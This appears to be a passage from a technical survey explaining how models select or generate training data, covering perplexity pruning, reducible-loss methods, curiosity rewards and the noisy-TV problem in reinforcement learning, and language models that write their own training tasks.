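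Pruning also changed the subject matter of the training data. In the Pile, the shares of code and of scientific papers from two large archives fell by at least a factor of three, while the share of web pages nearly doubled. Models trained on pruned data scored lower on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and logic, in all four comparisons with unpruned data. The largest drop, from 4.88 to 2.91, was for the larger model on the Pile. Ankner and colleagues leave the effect of cutting code and papers to future work. Discarding code because it is predictable could well make a model worse at formal reasoning.

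Their results also cast doubt on the earlier measurements. On the Pile, the pruned model's perplexity on held-out text worsened from 7.83 to 8.51, even as its accuracy on the tasks improved. Training on a selected half fits the model to a different mix of text from the full dataset, so its perplexity on the full dataset is a poor measure of its usefulness. Marion and colleagues measured their 1% improvement using this kind of perplexity.

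Newer work doesn't settle which texts to keep. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with their estimated influence on a model's benchmark results. On a Java benchmark, samples with low or high perplexity seemed more useful than those in between, contrary to the rule of keeping the middle. On a second benchmark, influence rose steadily with perplexity, and on a third it rose and then slowly fell. All the differences were tiny, and the study concludes that perplexity is ineffective for finding the most influential samples. *PPL-Factory* is more favorable to perplexity. It changes which examples it selects depending on how many can be used, and it reports better results than fine-tuning on the full dataset for reasoning tasks and comparable results for language modeling.

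### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, score an example by how much training on it would lower the model's loss on other data. They set aside a holdout set H, which the model doesn't train on. Call the data the model has already seen D, and let y be the label of a candidate example. Training on every candidate in turn and measuring the loss on H would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut:

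log p(H | D, y) − log p(H | D) = log p(y | D, H) − log p(y | D)

The left side is the improvement on the holdout set from learning the candidate. The right side is a difference between two losses on the candidate itself:

reducible loss = loss of a model trained on D − loss of a model trained on D and H

This is the same kind of swap that made BALD computable, and it works because the candidate and the holdout set give equal information about each other. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) therefore describes reducible loss as a measure of information gain. Reducible loss is closest to EPIG, which also scores a candidate by how much it helps predict other data, but it uses the actual labels and so doesn't need to average over possible ones.

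In practice, Mindermann and colleagues replace the second model with a reference model trained on H alone, which they can make small and train once. Their method, called RHO-LOSS, works as follows:

1. Train the reference model on the holdout set.
2. Record its loss on every candidate in the training data.
3. At each training step, draw a large random batch and compute the current model's loss on each example.
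4. Subtract the reference loss, and train on the tenth of the batch with the largest difference.

The approximations change the ranking considerably. On a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the ranking that used all of them had a correlation of only 0.51 with a near-exact version.

For the three texts, suppose the reference model has learned from a collection that includes physics textbooks:

| Text | Current loss (bits per token) | Reference loss (bits per token) | Reducible loss (bits per token) |
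|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Cookie notice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Physics passage | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The physics passage has the highest reducible loss, so the learner selects it. The random string scores zero because the reference model cannot predict it either, and the cookie notice scores close to zero because the learner has almost nothing left to learn from it. Once training lowers the current loss on the physics passage to 2, its score is also zero, and the learner moves on to other text.

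Mindermann and colleagues compared selection methods on noisy data by corrupting 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Training on the highest-loss examples reached 28% accuracy, because wrong labels produce high losses and the rule kept selecting mislabeled examples. Training in random order reached 85%, and RHO-LOSS reached 91%.

On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million photographs from the web with unreliable labels, RHO-LOSS needed two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that random order achieved in 50. It took 18 times fewer training steps on average across five network designs. The reference model could help even though it was only 62% accurate, because a small model and a large one both fail to predict a wrong label, so subtracting one model's loss from the other's cancels the noise.

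Nearly all of these tests used images. The two language datasets were small sentence-classification tasks, which say little about pretraining on billions of words.

### Scoring single tokens

A useful web page can include unhelpful text, such as a navigation menu or a garbled formula, so *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) scores each token separately. The researchers first tracked the loss on each token while a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

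Their score, which they call excess loss, is the current model's loss on a token minus the reference model's loss. They trained the small model only on the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. The other tokens stay in the input as context but don't contribute to the training loss.

After about 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the small model averaged 38.1% on nine sets of mathematics and science questions with token selection, compared with 21.6% with ordinary training on the same text. For a model with seven billion parameters, the averages were 66.2% and 55.8%. With 80 billion tokens of general text and code, token selection raised the small model's average on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

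The reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text, some written by people and some generated by GPT models. The baseline had no access to this text, even indirectly. In a second version, Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 29.8% with the curated text and from 6.3% to at most 7.1% without it. Most of the improvement seems to come from the curated text, though the second version also used different scores, based only on the reference model's loss and entropy, which may explain part of the difference.

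Reference models are still used for fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) reports that selecting tokens by excess loss works substantially better than training on all of them, though it also calls for more practical methods. *ESLM* (2025) drops the reference model from pretraining because training one takes a lot of computation and its choices may not carry over to other data. ESLM instead trains on the tokens with the highest loss or entropy, which takes less computation but brings back the weakness of the high-loss rule. In the *Rho-1* experiment, the loss of 11% of tokens stayed high, probably because they are inherently unpredictable, and such a rule would keep selecting them.

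### The cost of selection

To train on one example in ten, RHO-LOSS must compute the loss on all ten. Computing the loss on an example takes at most about a third of the computation of training on it, so selection can add about 3.3 times the computation of the training step itself. At that rate, RHO-LOSS saves computation only if it cuts the number of steps by more than a factor of about 4.3. On Clothing-1M, it reached the same accuracy as training in random order with 2.7 times less computation, including the reference model. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that RHO-LOSS also requires training the reference model and running it over the whole dataset, though developers can reuse the results across many training runs.

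Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted the computation used to select data for fine-tuning as well as the computation used for training. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the more elaborate selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget. They estimated that selecting by perplexity is worthwhile only when the model being trained is about five times the size of the model doing the scoring. Otherwise, a developer does better to choose a method that needs little computation, such as matching words between the candidate texts and examples of the target task, and can use the saved computation for more training.

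Selection can also discard text that a model could have used. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies pretraining with plenty of computation and little text, and concludes that filters designed by people may help at small scale but do worse than no filter as computation grows. Ankner and colleagues had found a hint of this when text was scarce enough that training had to repeat it. Pruning helped only up to the point where training on the full dataset would have taken two passes.

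*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reaches the more moderate conclusion that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text from a large corpus, and that a small set of excellent documents is too uniform to pretrain on. Marion and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could remove most pretraining data without losing performance. That may still hold where fresh text is plentiful, but the newer results make it doubtful as a general rule.

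### The reference data decides what counts

Reducible loss looks objective because it is a difference between two measured numbers. But the second number depends on what someone chose to train the reference model on. With other reference data, the same three texts could get these scores, with made-up losses in the last two rows:

| Reference data | Random string | Cookie notice | Physics passage |
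|---|---|---|---|
| Collection with physics textbooks | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Legal notices from websites | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 4 − 4.2 = −0.2 |
| A file that contains the random string | 9 − 1 = 8 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

The learner picks the cookie notice if the reference data is the legal notices, and the random string if the reference data is the file that contains it. A score of zero can mean either that a text is noise or that the reference data doesn't cover its subject. For example, a good passage in Finnish gets about the same score as the random string if the reference model was trained only on English.

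The experiments show the same dependence on reference data. Most of the tokens that *Rho-1* selected concerned mathematics, as its reference data did. Marion and colleagues got 0.69% better results when their reference model was trained on Wikipedia rather than Common Crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets, found that a simple classifier filtered text better than perplexity did. The classifier's examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly synthetic instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *DataComp-LM* kept the 10% of documents that most resembled these examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that such a classifier can be no better than the human selection it relies on.

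A developer can select training text using a benchmark instead of reference texts. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) finds web domains on which existing models with lower loss tend to score higher on the benchmark, and selects text from those domains. Models trained on the selected text typically did best on the benchmark used to select it. The method did slightly worse than a quality classifier combined with a language filter that people set by hand for each benchmark.

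The score also doesn't measure whether a text is true. If the reference data repeat a popular misconception, the reference model predicts it easily, and texts that repeat it can score as highly as the physics passage. Poisoned text in the reference data could have the same effect.

Mindermann and colleagues warn that their method might favor examples from minority groups, because a model learns the majority faster, or neglect them, because they contribute little to the average loss on the holdout set. They suggest training the reference model on data that represent all groups equally, even when the main training set is biased. Someone has to decide which groups to include and collect those data before the reference model can be used to score examples.

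## Curiosity rewards and the pull of random noise

A learner that asks a radiologist to label a scan too blurred to read wastes one label and can then choose from the rest of the pool. An agent that acts in a world has to go somewhere to collect its data, and it misses everything else while it watches one thing. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total reward. The reward normally comes from the task, such as the score in a video game, and in many tasks it is zero almost everywhere. If the first point is nine rooms away, an agent that moves at random will almost never reach it, so it has no reward to learn from.

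Researchers fill this gap with an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself from what it observes or learns. The agent then maximizes

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. The intrinsic reward does the work of an acquisition score, but the agent adds it up over many steps. It will cross a dull corridor to reach a place where it expects high rewards, and if the rewards there never run out, it has no reason to leave.

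### Prediction error, learning progress and Bayesian surprise

The simplest intrinsic reward is the agent's own prediction error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and it earns more the worse the prediction turns out. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward for taking action aₜ at observation xₜ and then observing xₜ₊₁ as a surprisal:

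prediction-error reward = −log p( φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ )

Here φ turns the raw image into a shorter list of features, because predicting every pixel is hard and mostly pointless. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, this reward is, up to constants, the squared distance between the guess and the actual features.

Prediction errors are usually large where the agent has little experience, so the reward draws it to new places. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, without giving them the game score. Depending on the features, the agents collected more points than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. It also avoided dying, since death returned it to the start of the game, which it could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because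 designers build games to keep rewarding players with something new. The reward can also encourage good play by accident. In a bowling game, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the agent played better than agents trained on the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike.

*Learning progress* rewards the improvement in the prediction, so an error that never shrinks earns nothing. One simple version compares the model's loss on an observation before and after training on it:

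learning progress = loss before the update − loss after the update

Information gain, D( p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ) ), can also serve as a reward, where θ is now a hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber rewarded an agent this way in 1995. Itti and Baldi later called the same quantity *Bayesian surprise*, a name still used in some work on automated science.

A fair coin shows how the three rewards differ over time. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads and has so far seen equal numbers of heads and tails.

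| Flips already seen | Surprisal of the next flip (bits) | Learning progress on that flip (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The surprisal never falls, as with coin B. Learning progress and Bayesian surprise fade as the agent becomes sure that the coin is fair, so an agent rewarded for either would soon get more reward elsewhere.

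### A television in a maze

The *noisy-TV problem* is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never stops watching. Burda and colleagues explain that even when the agent has a perfect model of the world, the expected prediction-error reward for an action equals the entropy of its outcome, so the agent will look for the most random outcome it can find.

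Researchers tested the thought experiment literally in a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. The task's only reward was one point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also earned a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

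Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel, so the agent could produce an unpredictable picture at any time. If the television had 32 equally likely channels, for example, each press would give 5 bits of surprisal, however many times the agent had pressed before. Learning became drastically slower with both kinds of features they tried. With a task reward as well as the curiosity reward, some agents did eventually learn to reach the goal consistently after long training.

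In 2017, Pathak and colleagues proposed learning features by training a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. Such features should ignore things the agent cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind. But if the agent has a remote control for a noisy television, it can influence the noise. The change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so training can favor features that encode the screen.

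*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) compares the television with its own finding in a maze where the agent could fire a weapon. It proposes rewarding an observation only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from places it remembers. The view after a shot is one step away from the view before it, so it doesn't count as new, and neither would another channel on the television.

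Burda and colleagues hadn't seen the problem in their games, so they built an environment to show it. Later work found it in games that weren't designed to show it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores 24 rooms on the first level and rarely scores. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested agents on it with "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the last action instead of the one just chosen. An agent with a prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so its error there never went away. It averaged 400 points, while the same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497.

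Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a similar trap in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on prediction error repeatedly drove in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it also couldn't predict. An earlier version of the work, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), reports that the agent's score rose during this time because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The rising score would have made its exploration look successful, although the agent was covering much less of the maze.

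A source can trap an agent without being truly random. Burda and colleagues point out that a model too simple for its task, a poor learning algorithm or a missing piece of information has the same effect. An encrypted file is completely determined by its key and contents, but it looks random to an agent without the key. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a curious warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot because it doesn't understand what the other is trying to do. An agent that can rewrite its own observations (a "delusion box") always has a source of noise available.

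### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' second paper of 2018 tried to keep the prediction error and get rid of the randomness. In *random network distillation*, or RND, the agent doesn't predict what happens next. It predicts the output of a second neural network that has random weights and never changes:

1. Set up a target network f with random weights and freeze it.
2. Train a predictor network g to reproduce f's output on every observation x that the agent makes.
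3. Reward the agent with the predictor's remaining error, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The output of the target network means nothing. Its use is that the predictor gets better at reproducing it for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error signals an unfamiliar observation. In a small test, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor mostly on handwritten zeros, with a varying number of images of another digit mixed in. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the lower its error on new ones. (A perfect training method might find a predictor that matches the target on every possible input, and the reward would then vanish everywhere. In practice, ordinary training doesn't do this.)

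OpenAI expected random network distillation (RND) to resist noise because it avoids some sources of prediction error. A predictor may make errors because it has seen too few similar examples, which is the source an explorer should care about. It may also make errors because the thing it predicts is random, because it lacks information or is too simple, or because training failed to find the best predictor. RND removes randomness from the thing being predicted, since the target network always gives the same output for the same image. The predictor can also have the same design as the target, so it is able to represent the right answer. OpenAI concluded that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem."

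With sticky actions still on, RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms. On Private Eye, RND averaged 8,666 points, compared with 33 for the prediction-error bonus and 105 for no bonus. RND made little difference on some other games, and on Pitfall! no method scored any points.

But sticky actions are a mild kind of noise. They make it uncertain which of two familiar rooms the agent will see next, and the predictor already does well on both views. A television that keeps showing new pictures is a harder case. Each picture has a fixed target, so RND's error on it is epistemic and training could remove it, but by then the television is showing another picture. The number of possible 84 × 84 grayscale images, the size that the curiosity experiments used, has about 17,000 digits. An agent that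 watches static can in this sense keep learning indefinitely, but only about how a random network responds to static.

### When the television has many pictures

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested RND in worlds with that kind of television. In a simple grid of connected rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs from CIFAR-10. The agents in the two video games received no task reward, so only curiosity could draw them away from the noise.

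In the grid and both games, RND explored well without the television but poorly with it. The agents rewarded for ordinary prediction error also did badly, including the one that used Pathak and colleagues' features.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested *ensemble disagreement*, in which the agent trains several models of the world and earns a reward equal to the variance of their predictions. As with BALD, noise should not affect this reward, because models that have all learned that the next frame is random should settle on the same average prediction. In the grid, the ensemble did keep its advantage with the television on, but it failed in Mario and Space Invaders. It did considerably worse still when they replaced the photographs in Mario with random pixels.

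They think that ensembles and RND stop measuring epistemic uncertainty properly when the trap contains many new states. This makes sense because, while the television is on, the ensemble receives a picture that none of its members has seen, and separately trained models tend to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. The grid's noise took only a small range of values, which probably let the members converge.

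### Predicting the noise

Their own remedy is to have the model predict how wrong it will be. For every action, the network outputs a mean μ for the next observation and also a variance σ², its estimate of how far the observation will scatter around that mean. The agent earns only the error in excess of the expected scatter:

intrinsic reward = (x − μ)² − η σ²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract (for an image, the formula adds up over the pixels). For a fair coin with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 on every flip, the variance is also 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero. The idea resembles reducible loss, but an agent exploring a new world has no reference model, so it uses its own estimate of the noise.

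In a test without actions, a network learned that an image of a 0 always led to the same 0 and that an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The ordinary prediction error stayed much higher after the 1s. With the noise subtracted, both kinds of image eventually earned the same reward. In the grid of rooms, the television hardly affected the new agents, and in the two video games they beat every other method when the television was present. Without it, RND and Pathak and colleagues' features still did better in the games. In Bank Heist, the new agent discovered that the police would leave it alone if it robbed no banks, which let it drive around indefinitely. It explored extremely well in two of its five runs and well in two others, but stopped exploring in the fifth.

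The network has to learn the variance from the same errors that it is supposed to explain. It trains by minimizing

(x − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ²

The first term penalizes a variance that is too small for the errors. The second stops the network from explaining every error away with an enormous variance, and λ sets how strongly. For a steady source of noise with average squared error E, the variance that minimizes this loss is E/λ. The average reward from watching the source is therefore

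E × (1 − η/λ)

The noise cancels exactly when η and λ are equal. If λ is much larger than η, most of it stays in the reward. If λ is smaller, the agent loses reward by watching, which also keeps it away. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own results with different settings mostly follow this pattern:

| Test | η | λ | Share of the noise left in the reward | Result without TV | Result with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
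| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| Grid, new states visited | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| Grid, new states visited | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Grid, new states visited | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |

In the fourth row, the agent went from 85 new states to 5, even though the noise should cancel out. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the grid's observations are mostly empty, which biases the network against predicting variance. Another likely reason is that they set negative rewards to zero in the grid. Noise above its predicted level then earns a reward, while noise below it isn't penalized, so static yields a positive reward on average even if the predicted variance is exactly right.

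Without the television, the agent got farthest in Mario using the setting that failed when the television was present. A developer who tuned the agent in environments without a television would have picked that setting.

Subtracting the noise can also remove rewards the agent should have received. When the agent enters a room with rules it could learn but hasn't yet, its errors are large, and the network can account for them by predicting a large variance. The agent then gets little reward for exploring the room, as if it were a noisy television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of the two kinds of error, and that variance estimates get less reliable the farther the agent goes from what it knows. An exploring agent spends much of its time in unfamiliar places, so its estimates may often be unreliable.

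### Newer tests

Other groups have since looked for remedies. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, give the model a summary of the unpredictable part of each outcome after it has happened, and reward the agent only for what the model still gets wrong. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to learning progress and proposes monitoring it to make exploration robust to noise.

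The way progress is measured matters a great deal. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reran the early curiosity rewards in a world with predictable and random cells. Schmidhuber's 1991 prediction-error reward failed completely. His early form of learning progress did much better, but after the full run the agent's world model had a mean error of 2.94, slightly worse than after random exploration. The paper attributes this to a baseline taken from a single sample, which produces false rewards on the noisy cells. The coin table shows how such rewards can arise. After any flip, a learner that moves its forecast toward the outcome will find that same outcome less surprising, even if the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn. These gains shrink toward zero as the learner in the table collects more flips, but a neural network that takes equally large training steps throughout keeps making them.

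As before, RND failed in this test when it received the television's pixels, because each visit to a random cell showed it a new pattern. The best method without a learned critic finished with a mean error of 2.22, but late in training it still spent only 52.8% of its time in the predictable region. The study's own method, which adds the critic, needed over 21,000 fewer steps than learning progress to get below a mean error of 3.0.

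The damage from random noise can also be small. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared RND with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal without a separate curiosity reward. The test included a noisy room that the agent could enter but not control. The RND agent spent two to four times as long there as the SGCRL agent, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL, so most of the extra time did little harm. The RND agent also visited 91% of all states, compared with 36% for SGCRL, but this count includes the noisy room's states, which makes it weak evidence of thorough exploration. Any coverage score has this weakness unless someone decides beforehand which states are worth visiting.

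### Agents that seek entropy and agents that seek information

All of these agents use rough estimates of what they know. Theorists also study an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and no goal except to learn, which they call a *knowledge-seeking agent*. It keeps a list of hypotheses ν about how the world works, assigns each a probability w(ν), and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its forecast ξ is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by w(ν).

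There are two versions, which differ only in what they maximize. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the *entropy-seeking agent* to Laurent Orseau in 2011 and the *information-seeking agent* to Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter in 2013. Over a planning period that ends at time m, the entropy-seeking agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected surprisal of the observations it will make:

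entropy-seeking value = E[ −log ξ(yₜ, …, yₘ | actions) ]

The information-seeking agent maximizes the expected change in its beliefs:

information-seeking value = E[ D( w after observing yₜ, …, yₘ ‖ w before ) ]

For a single observation, this second value has another form, which *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, derives:

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) D(ν ‖ ξ)

This is the same disagreement among hypotheses that BALD measures.

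In a world without randomness, the two agents have the same goal, because every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty and all the uncertainty in the forecast comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. Coin C, which has either two heads or two tails, is an example. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) cites proofs that in all computable worlds of this kind, both agents eventually do as well as the best possible policy. In a world with randomness, noise distracts the entropy seeker from telling its hypotheses apart.

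An agent might explore a grid where it doesn't know the location of the walls and one square emits a random symbol at every step, drawn from 16 equally likely ones. Finding out whether the next square is a wall earns at most 1 bit of reward, and only once. The random square gives an entropy seeker 4 bits at every step, indefinitely, but gives an information seeker nothing if all its hypotheses agree that the square is random. An information seeker's total expected information gain over all its observations cannot exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs.

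Theorists had already proved a good deal about these agents when *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveyed the field, reported that nobody had yet studied the agents' behavior by experiment, and tested several of them in small gridworlds. The *AIXIjs* demonstration "Hooked on noise" puts the two knowledge seekers in a grid with a noise source. The entropy-seeking agent goes to the source and watches it instead of exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignores the noise and explores the rest of the grid.

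That makes information gain the better goal for an explorer, at least as far as noise is concerned. (An information seeker may still walk into a trap or break things to find out what happens.)

### What exact information gain requires

The gridworld agent could compute its score exactly because it had a manageable list of hypotheses. *AIXIjs* states that the only strong assumption behind its Bayesian agents is that the true world is on the list. To make that assumption safer, the theory includes every computable world as a hypothesis, but then nobody can compute the hypotheses' weights. Even this ideal agent cannot rule out that emeralds will turn from green to blue next Tuesday until Tuesday has passed. Similar hypotheses exist for every later date, so some of its uncertainty may last forever.

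Noise can attract an agent that computes its information gain perfectly if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose the agent believes that coin D lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.9 hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Because heads and tails are equally common, the agent's belief drifts back and forth between the two hypotheses. Over 10,000 flips it returns to even odds about 80 times on average, and each time the expected information gain of the next flip is 0.53 bits again, even though the agent calculates that the coin can yield at most 1 bit in total. These returns become rarer over time, so the coin attracts this agent less strongly than it would attract one that seeks entropy. But the agent is still drawn to a source that can teach it nothing, and it cannot notice the mistake because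 its hypotheses don't include a fair coin.

An agent that learns from images with a neural network has to approximate its information gain. Mavor-Parker and colleagues write that estimating epistemic uncertainty well for such complex inputs is still an unsolved problem. Burda and colleagues chose RND partly because methods based on information gain were hard to run in many copies of a game at once, which large experiments require.

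Each shortcut can still reward the agent for seeking noise. An ensemble can disagree about pictures just because they are new to it, and RND rewards every unfamiliar frame. A variance estimate works only if its settings suit the agent's environment, and a lucky training step can register as learning progress. A developer can at least test for the problem by giving the agent an action that only produces noise and counting how often the agent uses it. The results in Mario and the grid suggest trying several kinds of noise, since the ensemble passed with one and failed with another.

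## Language models that choose or write their own training tasks

A language model that writes its own exercises can trap itself with random noise by writing questions that have no definite answer, whereas a curious agent in a maze must first come across a source of noise, such as a television. Researchers take this risk because otherwise people have to write and check the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep doing this as models improve, and add that a model more capable than people might learn little from human-written tasks.

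*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improving systems by what they change. Some change only the prompts, memory and tools around a model whose weights stay fixed, which is quick and fairly easy to undo. Others retrain the model on data it selected or wrote, so mistakes in those data can end up in the weights.

### Selecting examples for one prompt

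*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) presents SIFT, a method that selects texts related to a prompt from a large dataset and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. The usual approach is to select the texts most similar to the prompt, but this tends to pick near-copies of one another, just as ranking scans by BALD did. SIFT instead picks the texts that together leave the least uncertainty about the response.

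SIFT represents each text by a list of numbers and assumes that what the model has to learn is a linear function of those numbers. The uncertainty about a prompt x\* after training on a set of texts X is then

σ²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, X) [K + λI]⁻¹ k(X, x\*)

where k measures how similar two texts are, K holds the similarities among the selected texts, and λ sets how noisy each text is assumed to be. The first term is the uncertainty before training and the second is the part that the texts remove. Because K records how much the selected texts overlap, a second copy of a text removes very little.

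Suppose a prompt asks about the dose of a drug and its side effects. The dataset has two near-identical texts about the dose, each with a similarity of 0.77 to the prompt, and one text about side effects, with a similarity of 0.63. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Texts selected | Uncertainty left | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One on the dose | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Both on the dose | 0.43 | 0.61 |
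| One on the dose, one on side effects | 0.09 | 1.73 |

Selecting by similarity picks both texts on the dose, while SIFT picks one on each subject. SIFT's score works like EPIG with the prompt as the only target. In tests on the Pile, SIFT consistently gave a lower loss than selecting by similarity, with little extra computation. Its estimate of the remaining uncertainty also predicted how much the training would help, so the method can use less computation on prompts for which the dataset has nothing useful. Like reducible loss, though, the score doesn't measure whether a text is true.

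*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from single prompts to whole sets of target problems, using what it calls a *test-time curriculum*. The model gets the target problems without their answers. The method selects related ones from a large pool of problems whose answers a program can check, and the model practices on them by reinforcement learning. The eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B became about 1.8 times as accurate on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40% to 62%, which suggests that it learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on the old ones.

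### Writing study notes

A model can also rewrite a text before training on it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call this method SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In one test, the model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications. A copy of the model trains on the notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The copy's accuracy is the score for the notes, and the model trains to write more notes like the highest-scoring ones.

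Before any training on the passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached when trained with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL scores each set of notes by how much the model improves after training on it, which is close to what an acquisition score should measure. The score is slow to compute because each set requires training and testing another copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Someone also has to supply questions with known answers. When the model learned from several passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

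### Proposers and solvers

In proposer-solver training, one role writes tasks and the other tries to solve them. Zhao and colleagues use a single model for both roles, and all its tasks are about short computer programs. The method starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged. The proposer writes a new program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees two of these three pieces and has to work out the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks its answer, and the rewards for proposing and solving both update the model's weights.

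The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. The mathematics score rose the most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family of models, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-collected mathematics problems.

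Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train the proposer and solver as two separate copies of the same model. Their tasks are mathematics problems in words, so no program can supply the answers. Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer trains to write questions on which the solver's answers are split.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and a question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
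3. The solver trains by reinforcement learning to give the voted answer.

Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to about 49 in mathematics and from 26.3 to 31.2 on general reasoning benchmarks.

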